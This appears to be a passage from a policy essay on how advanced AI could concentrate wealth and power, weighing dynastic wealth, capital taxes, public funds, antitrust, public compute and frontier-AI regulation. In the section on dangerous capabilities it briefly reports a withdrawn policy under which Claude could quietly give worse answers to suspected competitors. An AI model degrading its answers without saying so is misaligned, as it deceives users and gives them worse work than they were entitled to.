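| Expropriation | Henry VIII seized England's monasteries | Stronger, but the state gains the power |
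| Reform | Parliament ended the House of Lords' veto over most laws in 1911 | Weaker, if votes are people's only leverage |

Defection by insiders has removed more dictators than any other check. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed 205 of them, popular uprisings 32 and foreign intervention 16. AI would therefore do the most damage to the check that has been most effective. Stead and Hobbs apply the same reasoning to companies, whose leaders have had to keep boards and senior executives on their side.

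Trammell and Patel think that people could keep some leverage even if they were no longer needed for production, because they could still destroy things. They suggest that a society could deliberately preserve a limited form of this leverage, much as people who no longer do physical work go to the gym. A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* objects, in a comment on their essay, that the weapons they have in mind, such as engineered viruses, endanger people more than they endanger a state that runs on machines. If the threat did work, rulers would also have a reason to keep the population small or closely watched. The objection is convincing, at least once machines run the state.

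War has sometimes reduced fortunes quickly. The historian Walter Scheidel reports in *The Great Leveler* (2017) that the share of Japanese income going to the top 1 per cent fell from 19.9 per cent in 1938 to 6.4 per cent in 1945. The American occupation then broke up the big family conglomerates and redistributed farmland. A war between AI powers could also destroy data centres, but the winner might take over the loser's machines, and if machines did the fighting, governments would have no returning soldiers to reward.

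### How long great fortunes last

When 120 descendants of Cornelius Vanderbilt, once the richest man in the world, held a reunion in 1973, none of them was a millionaire. Arnott, Bernstein and Wu (2015) use this story in *The Myth of Dynastic Wealth* to argue that great fortunes soon disappear. They list ten causes of decline, including taxes, fees, charity, bad investments and division among heirs. If a fortune earns 5 per cent a year and each of the ten causes costs it 1 per cent a year, it halves every 14 years.

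Arnott and colleagues' main evidence is *Forbes* magazine's annual list of the 400 richest Americans. Only 34 of the people on the first list, in 1982, were still on it in 2014. When they included heirs, they found 69 of the original families, with 39 per cent of the list's total wealth. On average, the families on any year's list held less than half of the list's total wealth 23 years later.

But a family can drop off the list while getting richer. After adjusting for inflation, the wealth needed to get on it rose from $187 million in 1982 to $1.52 billion in 2014. A family that started at the threshold and grew its fortune by 6 per cent a year above inflation would have ended up more than six times as rich and still dropped out. The turnover came largely from new entrepreneurs overtaking old families. Trammell and Patel expect this to stop once machines do the entrepreneurs' work.

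Turnover among the richest may already be slowing. Fernholz and Hagler (2024), in *Rising Inequality and Declining Mobility in the Forbes 400*, grouped the people on the list into families and compared their rankings five years apart. The correlation between the two rankings rose from about 0.55 in the late 1980s to more than 0.7 after 2010, and fewer new families entered the top 100. Part of the change may come from *Forbes* getting better at finding rich people, which would make the list more stable. Most billionaires worldwide are still self-made (2,301 of the 3,302 that the bank UBS counted in 2026, according to Eastern Eye's *Billionaire wealth doubles in a decade as global fortunes approach $20trn*, 2026). The share with inherited fortunes rose only from 29.5 to 30.3 per cent in a year, according to SocialMag's *Héritage* (2026).

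Studies of surnames cover much longer periods. *Heterogeneous Dynasties and Long-Run Mobility* (2020) describes how Gregory Clark and Neil Cummins followed rare surnames in England and Wales from 1858 to 2012 and found that wealth persisted strongly across five generations. They estimated that a 10 per cent difference in wealth between families in one generation becomes a difference of 7 to 7.5 per cent in the next. At that rate, a family with 100 times the typical wealth would have three or four times the typical wealth four generations later, which would leave it comfortable but no longer powerful. The largest fortunes faded somewhat faster than those of the merely prosperous, according to ThinkAdvisor (2018).

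Barone and Mocetti (2020), in *Intergenerational mobility in the very long run*, matched the surnames of people living in Florence in 1427 with those of taxpayers there in 2011. They found an earnings elasticity of about 0.04, which means that if one family earned ten times as much as another in 1427, its presumed descendants earned about 10 per cent more in 2011. An advantage that lasts nearly six centuries is remarkable, but 10 per cent higher earnings are too small an advantage to give a family power over a city.

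All these families lived in economies where most income came from work, so the poor could save from their wages and heirs who had spent everything could get jobs. Full automation would remove both routes to wealth.

### Why the most patient owners could end up with nearly everything

In 1928 the mathematician Frank Ramsey conjectured that if some households are permanently more patient than others, the most patient will eventually own all the capital. Mitra and Sorger (2013) proved this for a simple model economy. As capital accumulates, its return falls until it is just high enough to make the most patient household keep its savings. Everyone else finds that return too low to wait for, so they spend their capital and live on wages.

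Trammell and Patel apply this idea to an economy in which wages matter little. They expect nearly all capital to end up with owners who start richest, save the most, take the right amount of risk and can commit themselves and their heirs to keep doing so. The Kelly rule, a formula for how much of one's wealth to stake, gives the right amount of risk. Suppose an investment doubles the stake 60 per cent of the time and loses it 40 per cent of the time. An investor who stakes a fifth of their wealth each time will grow about 2 per cent richer per round in the long run. One who stakes half will lose about 3 per cent per round, even though each bet is favourable.

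A small difference in saving is enough to concentrate wealth if it lasts. Suppose two families each own $1 billion and earn the same return, but one spends less, so its fortune grows by 7 per cent a year while the other's grows by 5 per cent. After 100 years the first has $868 billion and the second $132 billion, so the first owns 87 per cent of the total. After 200 years it owns 98 per cent.

A small group would need longer to overtake everyone else. If patient owners start with 1 per cent of all capital, and their wealth grows by 7 per cent a year while the rest grows by 5 per cent, they will own half after about 244 years. If automation raised the two rates to 30 and 20 per cent, they would get there in about 57 years.

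Shocks can prevent this result only if they take a larger fraction of the larger fortune. If both families lose half their wealth every 30 years, their shares are the same as they would be without the losses. But if only the patient family loses half, for example because of a steep tax on the largest estates, it has $108 billion after a century, less than the family that spends more.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that a family's habits last for centuries. Trammell and Patel expect founders to try to preserve those habits, since heirs who spent their capital in an automated economy could never earn it back. Family trusts can already stop heirs from spending the capital. American foundations must spend at least 5 per cent of their assets each year, but if capital returned 30 per cent a year, a foundation that spent only the minimum would still grow by more than 20 per cent.

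Newcomers to an economy can also change who holds its capital. Bouché and Pakhnin's *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation* studies an economy that people keep joining with no wealth. In some cases, less patient people permanently hold capital alongside more patient ones. But newcomers who start with nothing need an income to save from, so this protection would depend on wages or public payments surviving automation.

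### Reform and the California vote

Democracies can tax large fortunes at any time, if voters agree. In November 2026 Californians voted on a one-time tax of 5 per cent on the wealth of residents worth more than $1 billion. Opponents outspent supporters ten to one, with large donations from Google's co-founder Sergey Brin and other technology billionaires. According to WFTV's *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback*, 52 per cent voted no. In the same election, voters narrowly approved a ban on new state taxes on financial assets.

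Money was only part of the reason. California's Democratic governor also opposed the tax, warning that it was a bad deal for the state. In the same election, voters in Washington and Colorado supported higher taxes on incomes above $1 million. California's voters can still repeal the ban, though legislators cannot, because it amends the state constitution. The union behind the tax has suggested trying again in 2028, according to Hindustan Times' *California voters pass ban on wealth taxes*.

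AI could make such taxes harder to collect. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of them raises its taxes, and the investor then puts all new investment in the other. Trammell and Patel calculate that if capital earns 5 per cent a year, the low-tax country will have twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax country after about a decade. If capital earns 100 per cent, this takes no more than a year. Robot factories would also be easier to move than today's factories, because they would not need a skilled local workforce.

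### Inequality and humanity's long-term prospects

Concentrated wealth might do permanent harm even if it did not last. Schmidt and Juijn (2023), in *Economic inequality and the long-term future*, argue that income inequality in rich countries increases existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential. They think inequality lets elites capture public institutions, reduces trust and makes politics more polarised. Weaker institutions are worse at preparing for disasters such as pandemics, and polarised countries are more likely to enter conflicts and arms races. Schmidt and Juijn add that inequality seems to raise rich countries' carbon emissions and may lead people to care less about outsiders and future generations.

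One objection is that rich donors pay for much of the research on existential risk, and that a far-sighted elite might plan further ahead than voters do. Schmidt and Juijn reply that such research needs only some rich donors, and that a more equal society could still have them without letting them control its institutions. An elite that did control those institutions might be short-sighted, and people would struggle to correct its mistakes without democratic oversight.

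The weakest step is the claim that inequality causes the political problems. Schmidt and Juijn cite a study that found a correlation of up to 0.95 between polarisation in the US House of Representatives and inequality. But any two things that rise steadily over the same decades will be highly correlated. Schmidt and Juijn accept that polarisation may cause inequality, or that something else may cause both, in which case reducing inequality would do less to reduce the risk. Their later step, that conflict between nuclear powers endangers everyone, needs less evidence.

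Their evidence also mostly concerns inequality across whole populations. An OECD study that they consider the most promising on growth found that a one-point fall in the Gini coefficient, on a scale of 0 to 100, went with about 0.15 points of extra growth a year. It found no harm to growth when the very rich got richer. Of their points, the one about mistakes applies best to owners of AI, because a small group that nobody can remove could make a disastrous choice about war or technology and nobody could stop it.

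### Property, successors and rivals

The forecast of ever-growing fortunes depends on courts and police, or the machines that replace them, enforcing property rights for centuries. If, for illustration, the chance that a government confiscates the largest fortunes is 5 per cent each decade, those fortunes have a 36 per cent chance of surviving 200 years.

A group that loses its property may keep its advantages if its social position survives. American slavery is an extreme case of property that ended when the state stopped enforcing it. In 1860 slaveholders counted enslaved people as a large part of the South's wealth, but by the end of 1865 the law no longer recognised people as property. Philipp Ager, Leah Boustan and Katherine Eriksson found in 2021 that by 1900 slaveholders' sons had almost caught up with the sons of families that had been equally rich but had owned fewer slaves. Marriage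 and connections to other elite families seem to have helped them recover.

Owners of AI could avoid depending on the state by controlling the machines that enforce the law. Their power would then depend on that control instead of on ownership, and they would have to protect it from hackers, rivals and one another.

Owners also find it hard to control what happens after they die. Peter Thellusson, a London merchant who died in 1797, left more than £600,000 to grow untouched until all the descendants living at his death had died. At 5 per cent a year, it would have reached more than £10 million by 1856, when the last of them died. Parliament was alarmed and limited such arrangements in 1800, but it left Thellusson's will in force. After decades of legal costs, his heirs received little more than the original sum.

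An AI trustee might follow such a will more cheaply and faithfully than lawyers did. Stead and Hobbs similarly warn that values built into AI systems could outlast the leader who chose them. But new laws and technologies would make some of the original instructions obsolete, so someone would need the authority to revise them. That person could also change the founder's purpose. If nobody had that authority, the system might keep following instructions that no longer protected the fortune.

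Concentrated power is less likely to become permanent if several AI powers compete, because each can shelter the others' exiles, support their opponents and exploit their mistakes. But competition does not guarantee that ordinary people regain power. The Soviet government was under pressure from its rivalry with the United States for more than four decades, and Soviet citizens had no free national elections for most of that time.

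A rivalry can also end with one side far ahead. If a country with a tenth of world output grew by 30 per cent a year while the rest grew by 10 per cent, it would produce more than half of the total after 14 years. Other countries would have a strong reason to act before then, by copying its technology, cutting off its chip supply or going to war.

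## Proposals to spread ownership and access

Advanced AI could eliminate any of the forces that have ended concentrated power in the past. Some economists, lawyers and AI developers therefore want to spread ownership and access in advance, and their proposals target different premises of the argument.

A government could try to slow the replacement of workers. Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz suggest taxing robots and similar technology so that companies put more effort into tools that make workers more productive. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) point out in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* that steering invention towards human labour achieves little once that labour has lost most of its value. Most other proposals accept that machines will do more of the work and try to change who owns, controls or can use them.

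### Who would pay a tax on capital

Trammell and Patel recommend a worldwide tax on capital, with higher rates for larger fortunes and especially heavy taxes on large inheritances. They admit that such a tax would slow growth more than capital taxes do today, because an automated economy would grow mainly by reinvesting its income. Taxing inheritances should do less harm than taxing people while they are alive, because about half of what people leave to their heirs is money they would have spent if they had lived as long as they planned to.

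Albrecht objects that workers would end up paying the tax for as long as production requires their labour. Savers who require a 4 per cent return stop investing when a tax pushes their return below that. Capital becomes scarcer until it again earns 4 per cent after tax, and wages fall because each worker has fewer machines.

In the earlier example with an elasticity of 2 and depreciation of 20 per cent, capital per worker stopped growing at 3.7 times its starting level. With a 50 per cent tax on capital income net of depreciation, it would stop at 2.1 times. Wages would end up 13 per cent lower than without the tax, and giving workers all the revenue would replace only about three quarters of that loss. If the tax were worldwide, owners couldn't avoid it by moving their capital abroad, but they could still save less.

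That result applies to the long run. Existing machines remain when the tax begins, so their owners bear most of it at first. They would keep bearing part of it if they continued to save despite the lower return, as people who accumulate wealth for power might. The objection is also weaker if capital can grow without limit. With depreciation of 5 per cent in the same example, a tax could take up to about 45 per cent of the net return and still leave savers their 4 per cent. Capital and wages would grow more slowly but would not stop growing.

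A tax on spending avoids the problem, because people pay the same rate whether they spend now or later. Korinek and Lockwood favour it while labour is becoming less important but people still do most of the consuming. They show that a constant tax on spending is equivalent to a tax on wages plus a one-time tax on existing wealth. A 25 per cent tax on spending, for example, reduces the purchasing power of wages and existing wealth by 20 per cent.

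But a consumption tax does little to reduce the power of people who spend only a small share of their wealth. Someone with $100 billion who spends $100 million a year would pay $25 million, or 0.025 per cent of the fortune. Trammell and Patel therefore want to redistribute capital itself. Like a consumption tax, a tax on land and minerals would not discourage saving, but it could raise no more than the income from those resources, now about 5 per cent of world income.

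A government could also tax existing fortunes once and promise never to do it again. Japan imposed such a levy in 1946–47, with a top rate of 90 per cent, according to Hemel's *Capital Taxation in the Middle of History* (2024). If savers believed the promise, the levy would not discourage them from saving. Governments struggle to make the promise believable because they are tempted to repeat the levy once people have saved again. Hemel adds that keeping capital taxes low may not reassure savers either, since growing inequality increases the pressure for a larger seizure later.

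International agreement on tax is possible but fragile. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum corporate tax of 15 per cent, but the United States later secured an exemption from the main rules for its multinationals, which include the owners of most of the world's AI compute. Trammell and Patel fear that enforcement will get harder, because a tax haven full of robot factories could outgrow the countries trying to punish it.

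### Taxing AI as a harvest

Korinek and Lockwood also consider a more extreme economy, in which AI systems own all the capital and reinvest most of what they produce. Neither a wage tax nor a consumption tax would raise much there, so the government would have to tax the capital. They say the same analysis could apply if a few human owners held the capital and already had everything they wanted to consume.

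Each year the capital grows, the government taxes a fixed share of it for people to consume, and the rest grows again. If people value consumption next year at β times the same consumption today, and each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to their welfare, the best tax rate is 1 − β. With β at 0.96, a common estimate, the rate is 4 per cent.

Suppose the capital is worth $100 billion and grows by 20 per cent a year before tax. A 4 per cent tax raises $4.8 billion in the first year and leaves $115.2 billion to grow. A 10 per cent tax raises $12 billion but leaves only $108 billion. After about 14 years, the lower rate raises more money each year, and the gap keeps widening. The best rate depends on how willing people are to put off consumption for a richer future. If they are less willing, it rises to about 11 per cent in this example.

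The calculation maximises what people consume and largely leaves out power. Under the 4 per cent tax, the owners would still control a capital stock growing by 15 per cent a year, and the tax would work only if they let the government collect it. Korinek and Lockwood think monopoly profits could be taxed at much higher rates without harm, because they by definition exceed what a company needs to make an investment worthwhile. But tax officials would find monopoly profits hard to identify, because a high profit may instead be the reward for a risk that most investors lost money on.

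### Public wealth funds and promises to share profits

A government that owns shares receives part of the profits without raising taxes on investment. Korinek and Lockwood compare a public fund to insurance because it pays little if AI falls short of expectations and a great deal if AI transforms the economy.

Norway's oil fund owns about 1.5 per cent of the world's listed shares and is worth $2 trillion, or roughly $360,000 for each Norwegian. Governments there have agreed to spend only the fund's expected return, now estimated at 3 per cent a year, or nearly $11,000 a person. The money goes into the ordinary budget, so citizens receive it as public services.

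Voters wrote Alaska's fund into the state constitution in 1976, and since 1982 it has paid almost every resident a yearly cash dividend, which was $1,000 in 2025. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that the dividend did not reduce overall employment but did increase part-time work. However, the dividend is not politically secure. In 2016 the governor cut it by about half to help close a budget gap, and the following year the state's supreme court ruled that the constitution did not guarantee the payment.

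A fund would have to be very large to replace wages. A 10 per cent stake in Anthropic, at the $1.5 trillion valuation expected for its share sale, would be worth about $440 per American. A 4 per cent return on that would be less than $20 a year. A fund could also spread income but leave control concentrated, because its managers answer to the government and founders keep the decisive votes at companies such as Anthropic and Alphabet. A government that relies on AI profits would also lose money if it broke up the companies that earn them.

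Governments could instead give capital directly to citizens, a policy its supporters call universal basic capital. Huang and Manning, in *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth*, prefer this to a basic income because people who own assets depend less on a government's willingness to keep paying them. Huang works at Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that the company proposed capital accounts in June, along with wage insurance and a larger safety net.

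Huang and Manning cite the American GI Bill of 1944, which paid for veterans' education and helped them buy homes. The bill is weak evidence for an automated economy because much of its benefit came from making workers more productive. Russia's privatisation of the early 1990s is a closer precedent for handing out shares. The government gave every citizen a voucher for shares in state companies, but many poor people sold theirs for a few dollars, and a small group soon controlled the most valuable firms. A government could prevent this by restricting sales. Trammell and Patel suggest that the state might have to limit how fast people spend their assets.

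Companies can also promise to share exceptional profits through a windfall clause. For example, a company might pledge half of any yearly profit above $1.2 trillion, about 1 per cent of world output. The pledge would cost nothing today because no company earns that much. If the company's yearly profit reached $2 trillion, it would owe $400 billion, or about $49 for each person in the world.

A company's promise to share a future windfall is easy to make early and tempting to break later. In 2019 OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and assigned anything beyond that to its charity. When it restructured in 2025, it removed the cap and gave the charity a 26 per cent stake instead. The charity may do well from that stake, but the change shows that a company can renegotiate its promise before the windfall arrives. A contract that outsiders could enforce would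 be harder to change.

### Competition, licences and public compute

Measures to spread control target the second premise. Governments can use antitrust law to break up a company or make it deal fairly with rivals. For example, a regulator could require cloud companies that train their own models to rent chips to competing developers on equal terms, much as the Bell break-up gave long-distance companies equal access to local lines. Huang and Manning suggest regulating cloud computing as a public utility. The usual objection is that price regulation discourages companies from building more capacity, which matters when chips are scarce. A rule that requires equal terms but doesn't set prices avoids most of that problem, but it doesn't make compute cheap.

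Compulsory licensing would require a dominant developer to share its technology, either for a fee or for free. Like Bell's free patents, a licence to a frontier model would help other industries more than direct rivals, unless those rivals also had the chips to run the model. Developers might invest less if they expected to have to share the results, which is a reason to reserve compulsory licensing for a company that is years ahead of all others.

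Public compute would supply the missing chips. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, proposes a research commons where scientists could work at the frontier without joining a private laboratory. Governments, philanthropists and companies would fund it. Konwinski concedes that the commons could not match the largest laboratories' budgets, though it might not need to. In 2025 the European Commission announced plans for up to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. One of these could perform 10^26 operations in about a month, which is more than most of this year's Claude models took to train.

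All five together would have far less computing power than Google, so public compute could keep the state or its universities able to build a good model, but it would not make them equal to the largest owners. Public compute also gives power to whoever allocates the chips. An independent board or a fixed allowance for each university would make it harder for a government to reward its friends.

### Dangerous capabilities and the power to refuse access

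A developer cannot recall a model that people have downloaded, and users can train away its safeguards. If a model could guide an amateur through making a pandemic virus, one malicious user among millions would be enough to cause a disaster. Keeping the model on the developer's servers reduces that danger but lets a few companies decide who may use the most powerful technology and for what.

Anthropic has already shown how a company might use that discretion. Konwinski describes a policy under which Claude could give worse answers, without saying so, to users who seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic withdrew it after researchers complained. Konwinski accepts that advanced AI could help people build biological weapons, but argues that safety improves when many researchers can find mistakes, as it has in medicine and aviation.

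The argument for openness is stronger for models that threaten software than for those that threaten human health. If a model finds flaws in software, its developer can give defenders a few months to repair them before publishing the weights, but nobody can fix weaknesses in the human immune system that quickly. A sensible rule might therefore allow the delayed release of models that are dangerous mainly to computers and restrict those that could help create a pandemic. General-purpose models often have both abilities, so someone would still have to decide which ones to release. A public agency with published rules and a right of appeal could make that decision, instead of the companies that profit from it.

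### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

The most detailed recent plan for such an agency comes from the head of one of those companies. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes a law with five elements. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* gives the details:

- Developers would assess risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as before release.
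- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use.
- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's.
- A developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successors.
- An agency could stop models from passing certain capability thresholds until safety had improved to match.

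David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, calls the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports his argument that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance and small companies cannot. If the rules cost each company $30 million a year, a company earning $30 billion would spend 0.1 per cent of its revenue on compliance, while one earning $30 million would spend all of it.

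Amodei's plan would cover only frontier companies, which answers much of this objection. The FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress, also scales its duties to a company's revenue and resources, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, by amuseonx, says the bill's heaviest requirements would apply only to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. It also warns that a shortage of licensed assessors could delay new competitors. Exempting small companies also has a drawback, because a small model that anyone can download and alter may be dangerous too.

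Sacks had made a different objection in September. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) quotes him saying that Anthropic and OpenAI form a duopoly, can slow down whenever they like and should not get an exemption from antitrust law to "form a cartel". The antitrust warning is sound, since companies allowed to agree on how fast to improve their products could also agree on prices. But it is a reason to have a public agency set the pace, because a company that slows down alone may lose its place to a less careful one.

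The plan would probably have mixed effects on the concentration of power. With a 90-day wait, a developer could use one model to build a much better one at most about four times a year, which would limit the most powerful way to widen a lead. Capability thresholds would let weaker companies catch up with the leaders but would also stop anyone from overtaking them. The government would have the power to block models, and in August a judge found that it had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticizing it. Any such law would therefore need to give developers quick access to independent courts.

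Other critics think the plan does too little. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want a permanent ban on AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Congress had passed neither proposal by early December.

### Bargaining over data

Writers, scientists and others who produce information that AI companies want could also withhold it. Information is easy to copy, so a single journalist who refuses to license an article has almost no effect on a model. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* proposes that these people pool their rights and let trusted organisations negotiate for them. The organisations could demand payment, reports on how companies use the data, or limits on what the resulting models may do. Because competition authorities might treat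 the pool as a cartel, the proposal includes a legal exemption.

Experience with news suggests this works only when the buyer cannot easily leave. After Australia passed a law in 2021 to make platforms bargain with publishers, Google and Facebook signed deals worth roughly A$200 million a year. When Canada passed a similar law, Facebook's owner, Meta, blocked news there instead of paying. Authors had more success in 2025, when Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, to settle a lawsuit over pirated copies. But the judge had already ruled that training on lawfully bought books was legal, so the settlement does not show that authors can charge for training.

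Payment for data could even help the largest companies, since a university cannot spend $1.5 billion on books. To counter this, the proposal includes a shared pool of data that everyone except the market leaders could use freely. A bigger weakness is that developers already have most of the text they need and increasingly train on their own models' output. Organizations and people with new and scarce information, such as hospitals with patient records, have the most bargaining power.

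### Access to enhancement

Policy on the fifth premise has to deal with enhancements that are weak today but might become strong. A ban on selecting embryos for intelligence prevents parents from competing to enhance their children, but people who can pay a foreign company can evade it most easily, as some British patients already do. This evasion hardly matters when the gain is a few IQ points, but if the gain were 30 points, a ban that only the rich could evade would make inequality worse.

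Governments can instead use public funding to try to make access equal. Israel pays for IVF for women up to 45 until they have two children, and Israelis use it more than almost any other population. About one baby in 20 there is born through IVF, roughly twice the American share. Removing most of the cost therefore widens access considerably, but the great majority of parents still conceive without treatment.

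Funding may not reach the people who most need it. Marianne Bitler and Lucie Schmidt found in 2012 that American state laws requiring insurers to cover infertility treatment increased its use mainly among older, more educated women. Poorer women are less likely to have private insurance, and treatment requires time off work. A public programme could reach more of them, but paying for one IVF cycle for every American birth would cost about $72 billion a year. Because some of the benefit of intelligence comes from having more of it than other people, a health service would do better to pay first for preventing serious disease.

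Price limits suit drugs better than IVF because factories can copy a pill cheaply. Buchanan, Cole and Keohane proposed an international institution that could license a patented invention to other producers if the invention was spreading too slowly, and compensate the patent holder. Companies might respond by developing fewer treatments, though governments could offset this with prizes for new ones. Generic HIV drugs show how far prices can fall when other manufacturers are allowed to compete.

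### Measures that need leverage now

Huang and Manning argue that by the time people see the need for large-scale redistribution, they may have lost the power to demand it. Trammell and Patel instead expect redistribution to become easier as long as democracy lasts, because governments will no longer have to reward hard work and voters see inherited income as less deserved than wages. Both could be right, because Trammell and Patel assume that voters keep the power that Huang and Manning say they may lose.

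The proposals differ in what they require after a government adopts them.

| Measure | What it needs in order to keep working |
|---|---|
| Yearly tax on capital | Voters who can remove the government, and owners whom it can reach |
| Public wealth fund | Courts that protect the fund and politicians who keep paying out |
| Shares held by citizens | Courts that protect small owners, and limits on selling |
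| Windfall promise | A court that can enforce it against the richest company in the world |
| Published model weights | Chips and electricity to run them |
| Bargaining over data | Developers who still want new information from people |

Only published weights, run on hardware that people already own, would work without continued cooperation from a court, government or company. While votes still count, widely held shares would be somewhat safer than a yearly payment, because a government could take them only by confiscating property from most of its voters.

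Acting early is risky. A fund that bought AI shares at today's prices could lose much of its money if AI companies did worse than expected, and a tax designed for full automation could reduce wages if people still did most of the work. Preparing to act is less risky. Hemel points out that governments cannot tax capital well without officials who can value it and legal records of who owns it, and that these are hard to build from scratch. A country could create them now and set the tax rates later, though savers might take this as a sign that new taxes are coming.

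Workers could bargain for a share of ownership without new legislation. In October 2024, American dockworkers closed ports from Maine to Texas for three days and won a pay rise of about 62 per cent over six years. The contract they settled in January 2025 also restricted automation. They could have asked for shares in the automated terminals instead, but they would have had the bargaining power to do so only while the ports still needed them to unload ships.
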